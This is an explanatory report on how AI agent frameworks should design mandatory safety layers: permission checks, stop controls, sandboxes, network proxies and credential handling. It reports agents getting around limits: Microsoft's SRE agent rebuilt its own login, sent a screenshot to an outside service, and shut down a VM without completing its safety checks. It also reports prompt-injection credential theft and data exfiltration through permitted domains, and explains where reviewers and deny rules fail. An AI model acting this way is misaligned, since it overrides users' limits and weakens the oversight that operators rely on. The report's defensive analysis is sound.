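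A fixed rule can also lock people out by mistake. Hodges and colleagues therefore suggest that server software set the rule's duration to zero by default, so that HSTS stays off until a site owner turns it on. They also warn browser makers that if users can delete a stored HSTS rule, an attacker's code might delete it silently.

The protection has gaps. On a first visit the browser has no stored rule, so browser makers build in a list of sites. A browser that does not follow the standard ignores the rule, so a frustrated user might reach the site by switching browsers.

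A backup service could similarly tell agent frameworks that every deletion needs a person's approval. The framework would then refuse any unapproved deletion, whatever the developer had configured. But a few companies make most browsers, while anyone can write an agent framework, so the backup service couldn't count on every framework to enforce the rule. It would do better to enforce it on its own servers. Also, a person who can't open a page will often give up, but a model that is refused may look for another way to delete the backups.

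### Firefox's signature requirement for extensions

Firefox extensions are small programs that can read and change the pages a user visits. By 2015, Firefox's maker, Mozilla, was struggling with unwanted software that installed extensions without the user's informed consent, often to insert advertisements or change the search engine. That year, it announced that every extension would need Mozilla's signature. Users could at first turn off the requirement with a hidden preference, but from Firefox 48, released in August 2016, that preference no longer worked in the ordinary release and beta versions.

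Mozilla removed the switch because the software it wanted to stop could have flipped it. A program that can install an extension in a user's browser can usually also edit the browser's preferences, so this would have taken the attacker only one more line of code.

Extension developers still needed to test unsigned code. Mozilla let them load an extension temporarily, until the browser restarted, and kept the preference in Nightly and Developer Edition, its versions for testers and developers. It also published builds of the ordinary versions without the Firefox name and logo, in which the preference still worked. A developer who wants to use the preference has to install a different program, which takes a few minutes but is hard to do by accident. Users of the ordinary version keep their protection.

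In May 2019, a certificate that Mozilla used for signing expired, and the requirement caused Firefox to disable almost all extensions. People with the ordinary version had no supported setting to restore them. Mozilla began distributing a fix within a day. The failure also disabled NoScript, an extension that the privacy-focused Tor Browser relies on for some of its security. Tor Browser is based on a version of Firefox that had kept the preference, so the Tor Project could advise its users to turn off the signature check until the fix arrived. A layer that fails closed can also disable other protections, so its maintainer needs a tested way to repair it quickly.

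An agent that can edit its own configuration is in much the same position as the unwanted software. A separate developer build would suit many agent frameworks. But Mozilla could examine an extension before signing it, while nobody can sign an agent's tool calls in advance because the model composes them during the task. The signature requirement also couldn't stop malware with enough access to replace the browser itself. An agent framework has the same weakness if the agent can write to the framework's files.

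### Java's optional permission layer

The programming language Java had a permission layer, called the Security Manager, from its first release in the 1990s. It was originally for applets, small programs that a web page sent to the visitor's computer, and it could stop them from reading files or opening network connections. Developers could also use it for programs on their own computers and servers, but there it was off by default.

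To use it well, a developer had to write a policy listing what each part of the program could do. Most large programs depend on many libraries by other people, and the developer had to work out which permissions each one needed. A missing permission could make the program fail while running. Checking permissions also slowed programs down.

JEP 411, a 2021 proposal from Java's maintainers, said that developers had rarely used the Security Manager to protect server programs and that it took a lot of work to maintain. Java 17 marked it for removal that year. JEP 486 permanently disabled it in Java 24, released in March 2025, so developers can no longer turn it on. The maintainers direct those who need isolation to containers and operating system sandboxes.

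Java's maintainers made the opposite decision to Mozilla's, and they had good reasons. Every new Java feature had to work with the Security Manager, which hardly anyone used, and other systems could isolate a program from the outside. Making the Security Manager mandatory would probably not have saved it, since developers who could not write a correct policy would have been tempted to grant every permission.

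Agent frameworks can easily repeat this design. If a maintainer offers detailed permission rules for each tool but leaves them off by default and relies on every developer to write them, few developers are likely to use them. Developers would be more likely to use a short built-in policy that works for most programs.

However, the low use of the Security Manager is weaker evidence about demand. Browsers stopped supporting applets, and most servers run code that their owners chose, so the original danger of a stranger's program running on the user's machine had largely disappeared from ordinary Java work. Agents bring back a similar danger because a model can write and run a new script at any time, sometimes influenced by text that a stranger planted.

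### Guards on factory machines

Many factory machines have a door or fence with a switch that stops the machine when somebody opens it. Workers can often defeat the switch with a magnet, tape or a spare key. In 2006 the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, then called the HVBG, published a survey estimating that people bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or at times, and that bypassing played a part in about a quarter of accidents on machines. Both estimates describe only one industry in one country.

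Workers bypassed guards mostly for practical reasons. They needed to see or reach the moving parts a guard covered when they set up a machine, changed its tools or looked for a fault. Some wanted to work faster. Often the manufacturer had designed the guard for normal production and provided no safe way to do the other jobs.

Workers went without guards even though guards were required and their own hands were at risk. A developer who removes a safety layer from an agent may face no personal danger, so a maintainer should not expect fear of harm to keep the layer in place.

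Machine designers solve this better by providing a special mode for the difficult job. In a set-up mode, for example, the machine can run slowly with the door open, but only while the worker holds down a button. An agent framework could offer a similar mode for testing, where the agent works on copies of files and has no real credentials. The developer could then turn off the prompts without putting anyone's data at risk.

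The comparison with machine guards has limits. A disabled check in an agent can be harder to notice than a taped switch on a factory machine, because it can stay hidden in a start-up script. A framework developer can copy a setting to thousands of installations in an afternoon, whereas a bypassed guard affects one machine. Agents also sometimes look for a way around a check after a refusal, which machines do not do.

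### Six questions to ask of any layer

These cases suggest six questions for a maintainer who is deciding whether to fix a layer.

| Question | An answer that favours fixing the layer | An answer that favours a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm if it goes? | People who had no say, such as the users of an Android app | Only the person who turns it off |
| Is there a good reason to remove it? | Hardly ever, or each good reason has another supported route | Yes, and ordinary work depends on it |
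| Can the thing being limited reach the switch? | Yes, as unwanted software could in Firefox | No, because the switch is outside its reach |
| Can something else do the same job? | No | Yes, as containers can for Java programs |
| Does it work well enough to be worth forcing? | It is usually right, and it rarely breaks other things | It often blocks legitimate work or fails |
| Will it be worked around? | Only with effort that leaves a trace | Yes, cheaply and out of sight |

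A maintainer shouldn't give every answer equal weight. Forcing developers to keep a layer that performs badly may do more harm than good, even when removing it would harm outsiders. Users who see constant false alarms learn to approve everything, and developers look for a way around the layer. The maintainer should improve such a layer before making it impossible to remove.

If the agent can reach the switch that turns off a safety layer, the maintainer can move the switch somewhere the agent cannot write to, give control of it to an administrator, or put it in a separate developer build. Any one of these may be enough. If none is practical, the simplest answer is a layer that developers cannot remove.

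Developers can work around any safety layer in an open-source framework, so the existence of a workaround is not by itself a good reason to give up on a layer. It matters more how many people have a motive to use the workaround. Android's certificate check and the factory guards were both easy to defeat, but most of the Android developers had no lasting need to do so, while the guards got in the machine workers' way every time they set up a machine. A good test mode might satisfy both groups, but the workers would need it every week.

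Hermes blocks agents from wiping the root of the filesystem. Hardly anyone needs an agent to do that, and people who do can type the command themselves. There is therefore a good case for making the block permanent, although a list of forbidden commands will miss some disguised versions. By contrast, OpenParallax's strictest setting blocked so much legitimate work in its maker's test that a maintainer who made it permanent would soon have the same problem as the makers of the metalworking machines.

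## Deciding on permission checks

OpenParallax can make Shield mandatory and still let users loosen it because a permission check has three parts, and a maintainer can make one mandatory while leaving the others adjustable. The first is the checkpoint itself. The second is the rules applied there, which determine whether the framework allows a call, refuses it or refers it to a person. The third is the human prompt, the question that person gets, such as Hermes asking about `rm -rf ~/old-project`.

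People who argue about permission checks often mean different parts of them. A developer who is tired of approval prompts may not object to a rule against wiping the disk. A customer who asks for "mandatory permission checks" may expect a person to read every command, when the vendor has promised only a checkpoint.

### How the Claude Agent SDK decides on a call

Developers can use Anthropic's Agent SDK to build their own agents on the code behind Claude Code. Anthropic describes six steps, in a fixed order, any of which can settle a call:

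1. **Hooks** are small programs, written by the developer, that run before the tool does. A hook can refuse the call. It can also approve it, but the deny and ask rules still apply.
2. **Deny rules** refuse any call that matches them.
3. **Ask rules** send a matching call straight to the callback in step 6.
4. **The permission mode** is a setting for the whole session. The `default` mode passes the call on, `acceptEdits` approves file changes inside the working folder, and `bypassPermissions` approves almost everything.
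5. **Allow rules** approve any call that matches them. Harmless calls, such as reading a file in the working folder, also go through here without a rule.
6. **The callback** is a function the developer writes, called `canUseTool`. It can show a person a prompt or decide by itself. In `default` mode, if there is no callback, the SDK refuses the call.

Deny rules override allow rules, regardless of how specific either is. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that denies every command for `aws`, the tool that controls Amazon's cloud services. The rule also blocks `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, even if the developer has written an allow rule for exactly that command. This makes deny rules easy to audit because nobody has to search for a narrower rule that undoes them.

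Suppose an agent working in the user's home folder proposes `rm -rf ~/old-project`. The developer has written a callback that prompts the user for approval.

| Step | `default` mode | `bypassPermissions` mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks | Can refuse the call | Can refuse the call |
| Deny rules | Refuse it if one matches, such as `Bash(rm *)` | Refuse it if one matches |
| Ask rules | Send it to the user if one matches | Send it to the user if one matches |
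| Permission mode | Passes it on | Approves it, and the deletion runs |
| Allow rules | Approve it if one matches | Never run |
| Callback | Asks the user | Never runs |

So `bypassPermissions` removes the user's say over this deletion but leaves the developer's hooks, deny rules and ask rules in place. Even in this mode, `rm -rf ~`, which would delete the whole home folder, leads to a prompt or a refusal, and a call to an outside service that the organisation has set to "ask" still goes to the callback.

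Some of the SDK's settings are easy to misread. `allowed_tools=["Read"]` pre-approves reading but doesn't block other tools, so under `bypassPermissions` the agent can still run shell commands. A safety check in the callback won't run on calls that an earlier step has already approved. The TypeScript version of the SDK prints a warning about two such configurations but still runs the calls. Anthropic advises developers to put checks on approved calls in a hook, since hooks run in every mode.

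By default, though, a hook that breaks fails open. Anthropic's changelog (2026) lists a new option on 8 October, `onFailure: "block"`, which makes a hook that crashes or times out block the action "instead of letting it through". The option reached hook functions in the SDK on 3 November. If a developer moves a check into a hook without knowing about this option, the action will go ahead unchecked when the hook breaks. Maintainers who copy the design should make blocking the default for any hook that can refuse a call. Hooks that only send notifications can fail open without much harm.

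Rules can fail just as quietly. Someone who wants to protect a folder might write `Write(/secrets/**)`, but that rule matches no call. In Claude Code, the correct rule is `Edit(/secrets/**)`, which covers every tool that writes files. Developers should test each deny rule with a call it should block.

### How the order changed during 2026

At the start of 2026, `bypassPermissions` still prompted users before writing to protected paths, such as Claude Code's own settings folder. According to the copy of the changelog published by Matins (2026), version 2.1.126 removed those prompts on 1 May but kept the ones for catastrophic deletions. In June, Anthropic (2026) tightened the other modes by adding shell start-up files and the settings of several build tools to the protected set, because a line planted in one of these can run code later. Even `acceptEdits` began prompting users before changing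 them.

The prompt for catastrophic deletions also changed on 23 September. If the user doesn't answer it in the terminal within two minutes, Claude Code now blocks the command and suggests that Claude rewrite it. According to Anthropic, after three unanswered prompts Claude Code blocks further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message. This is a sensible way to fail closed because an agent working overnight can carry on with other work.

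The same check also shows how a fixed rule can end up with several off switches. Besides the variable with EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY in its name, Claude Code has four narrower ones that each turn off part of its deletion checks. One is for mounted drives, where deleting an ordinary build folder on a USB disk triggers the warning. Anthropic probably added these switches because the check was interrupting legitimate work. At least three of the five, including the one that removes the whole prompt, work only when set in the environment where a person starts the program. Claude Code ignores them in a settings file, which makes them harder for the agent to set.

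Anthropic made a larger change in August, when auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. By 28 September, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan and with every cloud provider, unless someone had chosen another mode.

Anthropic was less sure what to do when no person is present. On 29 September it made Python SDK sessions with no mode set start in auto mode if they ran through other cloud providers or had usage reporting turned off. It reversed this on 16 October, so a model could have been approving shell commands for 17 days for a developer who had never set a mode. SDK sessions with no mode set now start in `default`, which refuses any call that needs approval unless a rule, hook or callback approves it.

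The current default suits a developer kit better than auto mode or Microsoft's default of running every tool. If a developer has never thought about approval, the agent's first serious action fails, and the developer has to write a rule or pick a mode to continue.

The most worrying change concerns extensions. In October Anthropic introduced mods, plugins that can alter how Claude Code behaves. A mod can approve some calls that match a deny rule. Since 9 November, a mod's own tool calls have raised no prompt, even where a user's ask rules would require one, though deny rules and organisation policy still apply. In auto and bypass modes, mods that Claude writes now also turn on without asking the user. The reviewing model checks writes to the folder where Claude saves these mods in auto mode, but nothing checks them by default in bypass mode. If these mods have the same powers as the ones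 users install, an agent in bypass mode can write and load a mod that changes its own permission checks. A maintainer who wants permission checks to hold should let extensions add refusals but never remove them.

### Hermes Agent's fixed list and its limits

Nous Research's Hermes handles catastrophic commands more simply. It blocks commands on a fixed "hardline" list before they reach the approval system, so YOLO mode has no effect on the list. It also blocks any command whose quotation marks it cannot parse.

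Users can add their own unconditional refusals. According to Nous Research, patterns in a setting called `approvals.deny` block matching commands before Hermes checks for YOLO mode. A developer can therefore turn off every prompt and still forbid `git push --force`. This combination will suit many people better than either extreme, and it requires little work from the maintainer because the checkpoint already exists.

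Hermes also skips its dangerous-command checks when commands run in a container, an isolated environment for running programs, on the grounds that the container protects the host machine. Nous Research states that a user's own deny rules still apply there, but it does not list containers among the conditions under which the hardline list holds. Relying on the container is sound for protecting the host's disk but weaker for everything else. If a user passes a GitHub token into the container, a command there can delete a repository on GitHub's servers as easily as a command outside it.

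Nous Research acknowledges that pattern rules do not contain an agent. It calls them "a shell-command policy" and lists what they miss, including renamed programs, variables, aliases and scripts. For example, Hermes's `execute_code` tool runs Python that can delete files without passing any shell command through the patterns. In sessions on messaging platforms, Hermes asks once about the whole script. In a local session where the user has just typed a request and can answer prompts, it doesn't ask, and it checks only the shell commands that the script sends through Hermes's terminal tool. The agent could then delete `old-project` from Python without a prompt.

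Anthropic likewise warns that a Claude Code rule on a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program". A rule against `git push` misses `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Fixed pattern rules are still useful against a model's ordinary mistakes, because the mistaken command is usually written in its standard form. They offer much less protection against an attacker or a model that is looking for another way to finish its task.

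### How people answer prompts

Most of the evidence on how people answer agents' permission prompts comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and has an interest in showing that its automatic reviewer does better than people do. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reader would also approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were safe. Anthropic contrasts this rate with the response to plans, the outlines Claude presents before a large change. Users reject 39% of plans, which shows that they read some of what the agent shows them, but a plan can be unwelcome for many reasons unrelated to danger.

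A controlled experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, without running the command. The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

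Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. This means 110 commands got past both. Adding a review by one of these testers to auto mode would have caught about half a percentage point more of the dangerous commands.

The testers worked in somebody else's test environment and had no files of their own to lose, so people guarding their own work may do better. The rate may have fallen because testers got used to clicking yes, because they grew tired, or because those who hurried were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Whatever the cause, a framework that asks about everything produces the long sessions in which people did worst. Even the fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so asking less often is not enough to make prompts effective.

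Many users remove some or all of the prompts. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active users of its command-line program had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. It reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed something nearly as broad, such as any Python program, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode.

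Users seem to rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share passed 40% by their 750th session. Anthropic cautioned, in a text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the rise may come from people who always wanted fewer prompts and gradually learned how to get them. The later figures also exclude people who gave up on the product early, which could raise the share.

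There is little independent evidence on agents' permission prompts. Resilient Cyber comments on Anthropic's numbers but has none of its own. The closest independent comparison is Akhawe and Felt's browser study, in which people mostly heeded the kinds of warning that were usually right. Anthropic's numbers and the browser study both support keeping prompts for the few actions that users should often refuse.

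The choices offered in a permission prompt also matter. Hermes has a command that reads a user's past approvals and suggests rules to save, but it never suggests one for recursive deletion, even after a hundred approvals. Yet when Hermes requests approval for `rm -rf ~/old-project`, the choices include "always", and Nous Research's own example of a saved list includes `rm`. A maintainer could make the prompt as cautious as the command by offering only "once" for deletions, payments and other actions that nobody can undo.

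### How auto mode reviews actions, and how often it is wrong

In auto mode, Claude Code still applies the developer's rules first, except for allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code, such as one covering every Python program. It suspends those rules until the user leaves the mode. After applying the remaining rules, it approves most read-only actions and most edits in the working folder, and sends most other actions to the reviewer.

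The reviewer is a Claude model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it. It also does not receive the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. A first pass gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second pass reasons about the same material more carefully. Anthropic's default rules block irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, so if the user only asked for a tidy-up, the reviewer should stop the deletion of `old-project`. Claude then receives the reason and can try something else.

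On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two passes together blocked 0.4%. The share of dangerous actions that got through depends heavily on the test.

| Test | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
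| Attacks by Apollo Research, before and after improvements | 12%, then 7% |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday use because it comes from real mistakes. It is also the least certain. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, and the figure comes from an earlier version that ran on an older model than the current default.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For instance, one user said "clean up the PR", and the reviewer took this as permission to force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. Deleting `old-project` raises the same problem, because "tidy the project" can be stretched to cover it, and no rule about commands can settle whether that reading is right.

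Anthropic arranged for outside firms to provide some of the tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, withheld a set of attacks from Anthropic, and the improved reviewer caught about half of those it had missed before. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is only weak evidence that the reviewer works, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it, with only 0.09% succeeding in `bypassPermissions`.

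Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, so the reviewer may not have caused the difference.

This evidence makes auto mode a better default than frequent prompts for most users, though Anthropic warns that it does not replace a careful person when the agent is working on critical systems. Auto mode is also a poor candidate for a fixed layer because it needs a supported model, sends part of the conversation elsewhere for review, and changes whenever Anthropic changes the model or its instructions. If a user says "don't push" early in a long session, the reviewer can lose that instruction when Claude Code shortens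 the conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

### Stopping an agent that is already running

A permission check acts before a tool call. A stop control is the button, key or command a person uses to halt an agent that has already started. Stop controls become more important as people approve fewer actions by hand. In the February study, according to Resilient Cyber, inexperienced users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, even though the experienced users approved far more automatically. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this as a move from checking each step to intervening when something looks unusual.

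A stop button can't replace permission checks. An agent can delete the `old-project` folder before the user can reach the keyboard, and stopping the agent won't bring the folder back. A stop button helps with long tasks, such as an agent working through forty folders, but only if it stops everything the user thinks it stops.

Stopping an agent is harder once it can start other agents. Since 30 September, Stop and Escape in the VS Code version of Claude Code have ended only the current turn. Background agents keep running, and the user has to stop them one at a time from a separate view. In the terminal, pressing Ctrl+C twice at an idle background session disconnects the user but leaves a scheduled task that will wake the agent again. Both choices are reasonable, since people often want to redirect one agent without losing an hour of another's work. But someone who has just seen an agent delete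 the wrong folder wants everything to stop. Alongside the narrower controls, a framework should offer a single action that stops every agent and cancels scheduled work.

In a shared workspace, other people need to be able to stop the agent too. Anthropic added a Stop button to Claude's Slack version in September, and a day later added a line in the thread naming whoever had pressed it. This is a simple way to let anyone in the channel stop the agent while holding them accountable for doing so.

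The agent should have no influence over the stop control or the process that supervises the agent. In Hermes, a fixed guard prevents the agent from stopping or restarting the gateway, the program that runs the agent and connects it to messaging services. Neither YOLO mode nor a user's approval lifts this restriction. Nous Research has a practical reason for this: an agent that restarts its own supervisor can get caught in a loop. A person can still restart the gateway from a separate window.

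Frameworks can also stop agents automatically. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses it and resumes asking the user, and no setting changes those numbers. When Anthropic first described the design, an unattended run ended when it reached the limit. According to its current documentation, the run now continues without the blocked action. This preserves work when the reviewer is too strict, but it also lets a hijacked agent keep rewording a blocked action, and with a miss rate of several percent, one attempt will probably get through eventually. Maintainers should keep a limit that ends unattended runs.

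### Which parts to fix

The six questions from the earlier cases give different answers for each part of a permission check, and for the stop control.

| Question | Checkpoint | Rules | Human prompt | Stop control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm if it goes? | Anyone the agent's tools can affect | Depends on the rule | Anyone affected, if the person would have said no | Anyone the agent's tools can affect |
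| Is there a good reason to remove it? | Hardly ever | Often, because tasks differ | Often, as in overnight runs | Hardly ever |
| Can the agent reach the switch? | Yes, if it can edit the framework or load extensions | Yes, if it can edit the settings | Yes, if it can edit the settings | Yes, if it can restart itself |
| Can something else do the same job? | Partly, a sandbox | Partly, limits on credentials | Partly, a reviewing model | Partly, ending the process by hand |
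| Does it work well enough to force? | Yes, if every call passes through it | A few narrow rules do | Not when it appears often | Yes, if it reaches background work |
| Will people work around it? | Few have a motive | Yes, if rules block ordinary work | Yes, by clicking yes | Few have a motive |
| What to fix | The whole checkpoint | A short list of refusals | Refusal when nobody answers | The whole control |

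The argument for treating the prompt and the checkpoint differently is that a compulsory prompt trains people to click yes, while a compulsory checkpoint adds almost no work for them. The evidence supports the claim about prompts fairly well. The experiment shows that people are poor at judging requests and worse after many prompts, though it can't prove that the prompts caused the decline. A quarter of sessions also started with the prompts off. A maintainer who made a prompt compulsory for every shell command would mostly be entrenching the habit of clicking yes. Particular uses may still need a person's approval, by law or by company policy, so the framework should make approval easy to require and refuse the call if nobody answers.

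A checkpoint delays the user very little, since comparing a command with a list takes a tiny fraction of the time a model needs to write it. It makes more work for the maintainer, because every new feature that can take actions, such as a script runner, a sub-agent or a plugin, opens another route that has to pass through the checkpoint. Both Hermes and Claude Code have routes that bypass part of their checkpoints. Java's maintainers dropped the Security Manager partly because of continuing work of this kind, but every agent, unlike most Java programs, needs some decision about what it may do.

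A sceptic can reply that a checkpoint with an "allow everything" rule protects nobody, and for any call that rule lets through, this is true. Under `bypassPermissions` with no deny rules, `rm -rf ~/old-project` passes Anthropic's entire checkpoint and deletes the folder. A vendor who advertises a mandatory checkpoint without mentioning its rules is therefore promising very little protection.

But even a checkpoint that allows everything gives people a rule they can change later. A developer who sees a near miss can add one line that forbids deletions, and it takes effect at once, even in bypass mode. An organisation can impose the same line on all its developers. Without a checkpoint, they would first have to find every place in the program where a tool runs. The checkpoint also gives the framework one place to record what it allowed and why.

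The maintainer can also make the empty rule harder to set. Anthropic's SDK ignores a bare `*` as an allow rule, and auto mode sets aside rules with the same effect. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start in `bypassPermissions` mode with full administrator rights unless it detects a sandbox. A determined developer can still get around these measures, but they give someone in a hurry a chance to notice what the setting does.

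A list of fixed refusals answers more of the objection, as long as it stays short. It should cover wiping the disk, deleting the home folder, and changing the list itself. It should not cover deleting `old-project`, because people have good reasons to delete old folders every day, and if a framework always refused, many developers would soon switch to a fork that didn't. Whether to allow that deletion has to depend on a rule the developer writes, a reviewer that is sometimes wrong, or a person who may not be reading the requests.

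## Deciding on sandboxes, network limits and credentials

A permission check works only if a rule, a model or a person judges each command correctly, while a sandbox still restricts the agent when that judgement is wrong. If an agent may write only in `~/website`, the operating system blocks it from deleting `~/old-project`, even if the model made a mistake, followed planted instructions or got approval from a user who didn't read the prompt.

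### How the operating system enforces the boundary

Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, all use Seatbelt on Macs, which is part of macOS. The agent program starts each command with a profile of what it may do, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, refuses everything else. On Linux, all three use Bubblewrap, a small program that gives a command its own view of the computer. For instance, Bubblewrap can make the whole disk read-only to the command except for one folder. Any program the command starts has the same restricted view.

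Linux also has Landlock, which lets a program give up its own access to files before running untrusted code. Landlock is part of the kernel, so users don't have to install anything extra. Zed's developers once planned to use it, partly for that reason, according to a document preserved in *Delete planning doc*, a change to the editor's source code. The released version uses Bubblewrap, which some Linux machines lack.

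A container runs a whole program with its own files, processes and network but shares the host's kernel, so a kernel bug can let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which adds another barrier to escape. Virtual machines usually take longer to start, though microVMs, a stripped-down kind, are fast enough for interactive work.

Maintainers also have to decide which parts of the agent run inside the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but the agent's file-editing tools, hooks and MCP servers (programs that supply extra tools) run outside it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore tells people who leave the agent unattended to run the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox package.

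Using existing sandboxes is safer than writing new ones. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, the standard sandboxes and virtual machines held up, while the code Anthropic wrote around them failed. Zed's developers found one reason such code is hard to get right. After a user approves writing to a folder, the agent could replace that folder with a link to the user's home directory just before the sandbox starts. The swap must happen within a few hundred microseconds, but an attacker can keep trying. Zed checks for the swap and refuses to run the command if it finds one.

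### Why Anthropic and Microsoft put limits outside the model

Claude Code originally asked before every file change, shell command and network connection. After Anthropic added the operating-system sandbox, most commands inside it could run without a prompt, and Anthropic reports that permission prompts fell by 84%. The company doesn't explain how it measured this, and the figure covers prompts, not accidents. Still, the drop suggests that developers would accept a compulsory sandbox, because it saves them time, unlike the machine guards that factory workers tape over because they slow the work down.

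Neither approval nor model-based review would have stopped a credential theft that Anthropic staged in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like a colleague's routine request, and the employee ran it. One of its set-up steps told Claude to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic points out that its model-level defences are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user. Blocking access to the credentials folder or to unknown addresses would have stopped the theft. All 25 attempts used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often such tricks succeed in general.

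Microsoft came to a similar view after a series of accidents. Its Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems. In August 2026, after a year of running it, Microsoft described four incidents, none of which involved an attacker:

- The agent's GitHub token expired during a test. The agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login process, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens to disk.
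- It had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the internet.
- It came across a customer's credential in a code repository, repeated the credential in its report and stored it in memory alongside a reminder not to use it.
- It had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. When the logging service failed after the third, it recalled a similar case that had been safe and shut the machine down anyway.

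Microsoft concluded that a control within the agent's reach is "just one tool call away from being bypassed". It had been running the framework's own code on the same machine as the code the model wrote, so the agent could copy the login process. It now runs the model's code in a separate microVM for each agent and keeps the policy code and the platform's secrets outside. The microVM can make only the outside connections that Microsoft allows, so if the agent tries to send a screenshot to a stranger's website, the connection fails.

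Microsoft's Agent Framework, by contrast, leaves nearly all of this to the developer. This is understandable, because Microsoft operates Azure SRE Agent itself and can set fixed limits that the maintainer of a kit cannot. But a developer who builds a similar agent with the kit could have the same four accidents. The incidents show that an agent can get around its limits while trying to be helpful, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them because Microsoft doesn't say how many tasks the agent completed without trouble.

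### Network limits and permitted services

A sandboxed command in Claude Code can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the requested host name against a list of allowed ones. The list starts empty. When a command needs a new host, the settings determine whether the user decides, the reviewing model decides, or the request is always refused. Codex and Zed also block commands from using the network by default.

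The proxy can normally read the destination's name but not the encrypted content. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to disguise a forbidden destination as a permitted one, and that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data leak out. Anyone can open a GitHub account, so an agent with access to the site could send files to an attacker's account.

This happened to Anthropic with its own service. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that needs to contact `api.anthropic.com`. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's Anthropic key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The proxy let the upload through because the address was permitted. Anthropic fixed this by making the proxy accept only requests that carry the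 session's own token. Anthropic now treats each entry on an allowlist as permission to use everything that service offers.

Maintainers should let developers restrict a network permission to one account or operation, as well as to one host. They should also make narrow permissions as easy to set as broad ones. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, which describes Codex as of June 2026, setting `network_access = true` gives the agent's commands access to the whole internet. A second feature, off by default, restricts them to chosen domains. A developer who needs only one package server but stops after the first setting has removed the network limit.

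A closed network is a good default, but few developers could work with a permanently closed one, because installing a library usually requires a download. The maintainer can make a proxy the only route out and let developers decide what is on its allowlist. The agent must not be able to edit that list, so Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from writing to most of Claude Code's configuration folder.

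### Credentials that the agent can use but not read

Sandboxes usually restrict changing files more than reading them. In Claude Code and Zed, a sandboxed command can read most of the disk by default, and Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to hide. Blocking network access is then the main protection against a command sending a password off the machine. A developer who opens the network without also hiding the credentials makes them much easier to steal, even with the sandbox on.

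Keeping the real credential away from the agent is safer. Claude Code can give a sandboxed command a placeholder instead of a token. When the command sends a request to an approved host, a proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value. A command that prints its environment variables therefore prints only the placeholder. The developer has to list each credential and let the proxy decrypt the traffic, so few people are likely to get this protection without deliberately setting it up.

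AWS, Amazon's cloud company, built the same idea into Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents (Zorz, 2026, *Strands Box*). The agent holds placeholders for the keys a developer has configured, and a network gateway adds the real ones.

In Microsoft's stricter version, tools receive a handle that works for one tool call, one destination and one operation, then expires. A handle for pushing code to one repository doesn't work for another, so an attacker who steals it gains very little. Microsoft didn't have to rewrite tools such as `git`, because they request a credential in the usual way and the proxy handles the remaining steps.

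But hiding a key does not limit what it can do. If the storage service is on the allowed list, the proxy will attach the key even to a request to delete the user's old backups. The key therefore needs a credential limit, unless the proxy checks the operation, as Microsoft's does.

Placeholders also don't protect secrets that arrive as ordinary text, such as the credential Microsoft's agent found in a repository. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes recognised secrets from a tool's output before the model receives it. Such a filter will miss passwords that look like ordinary words.

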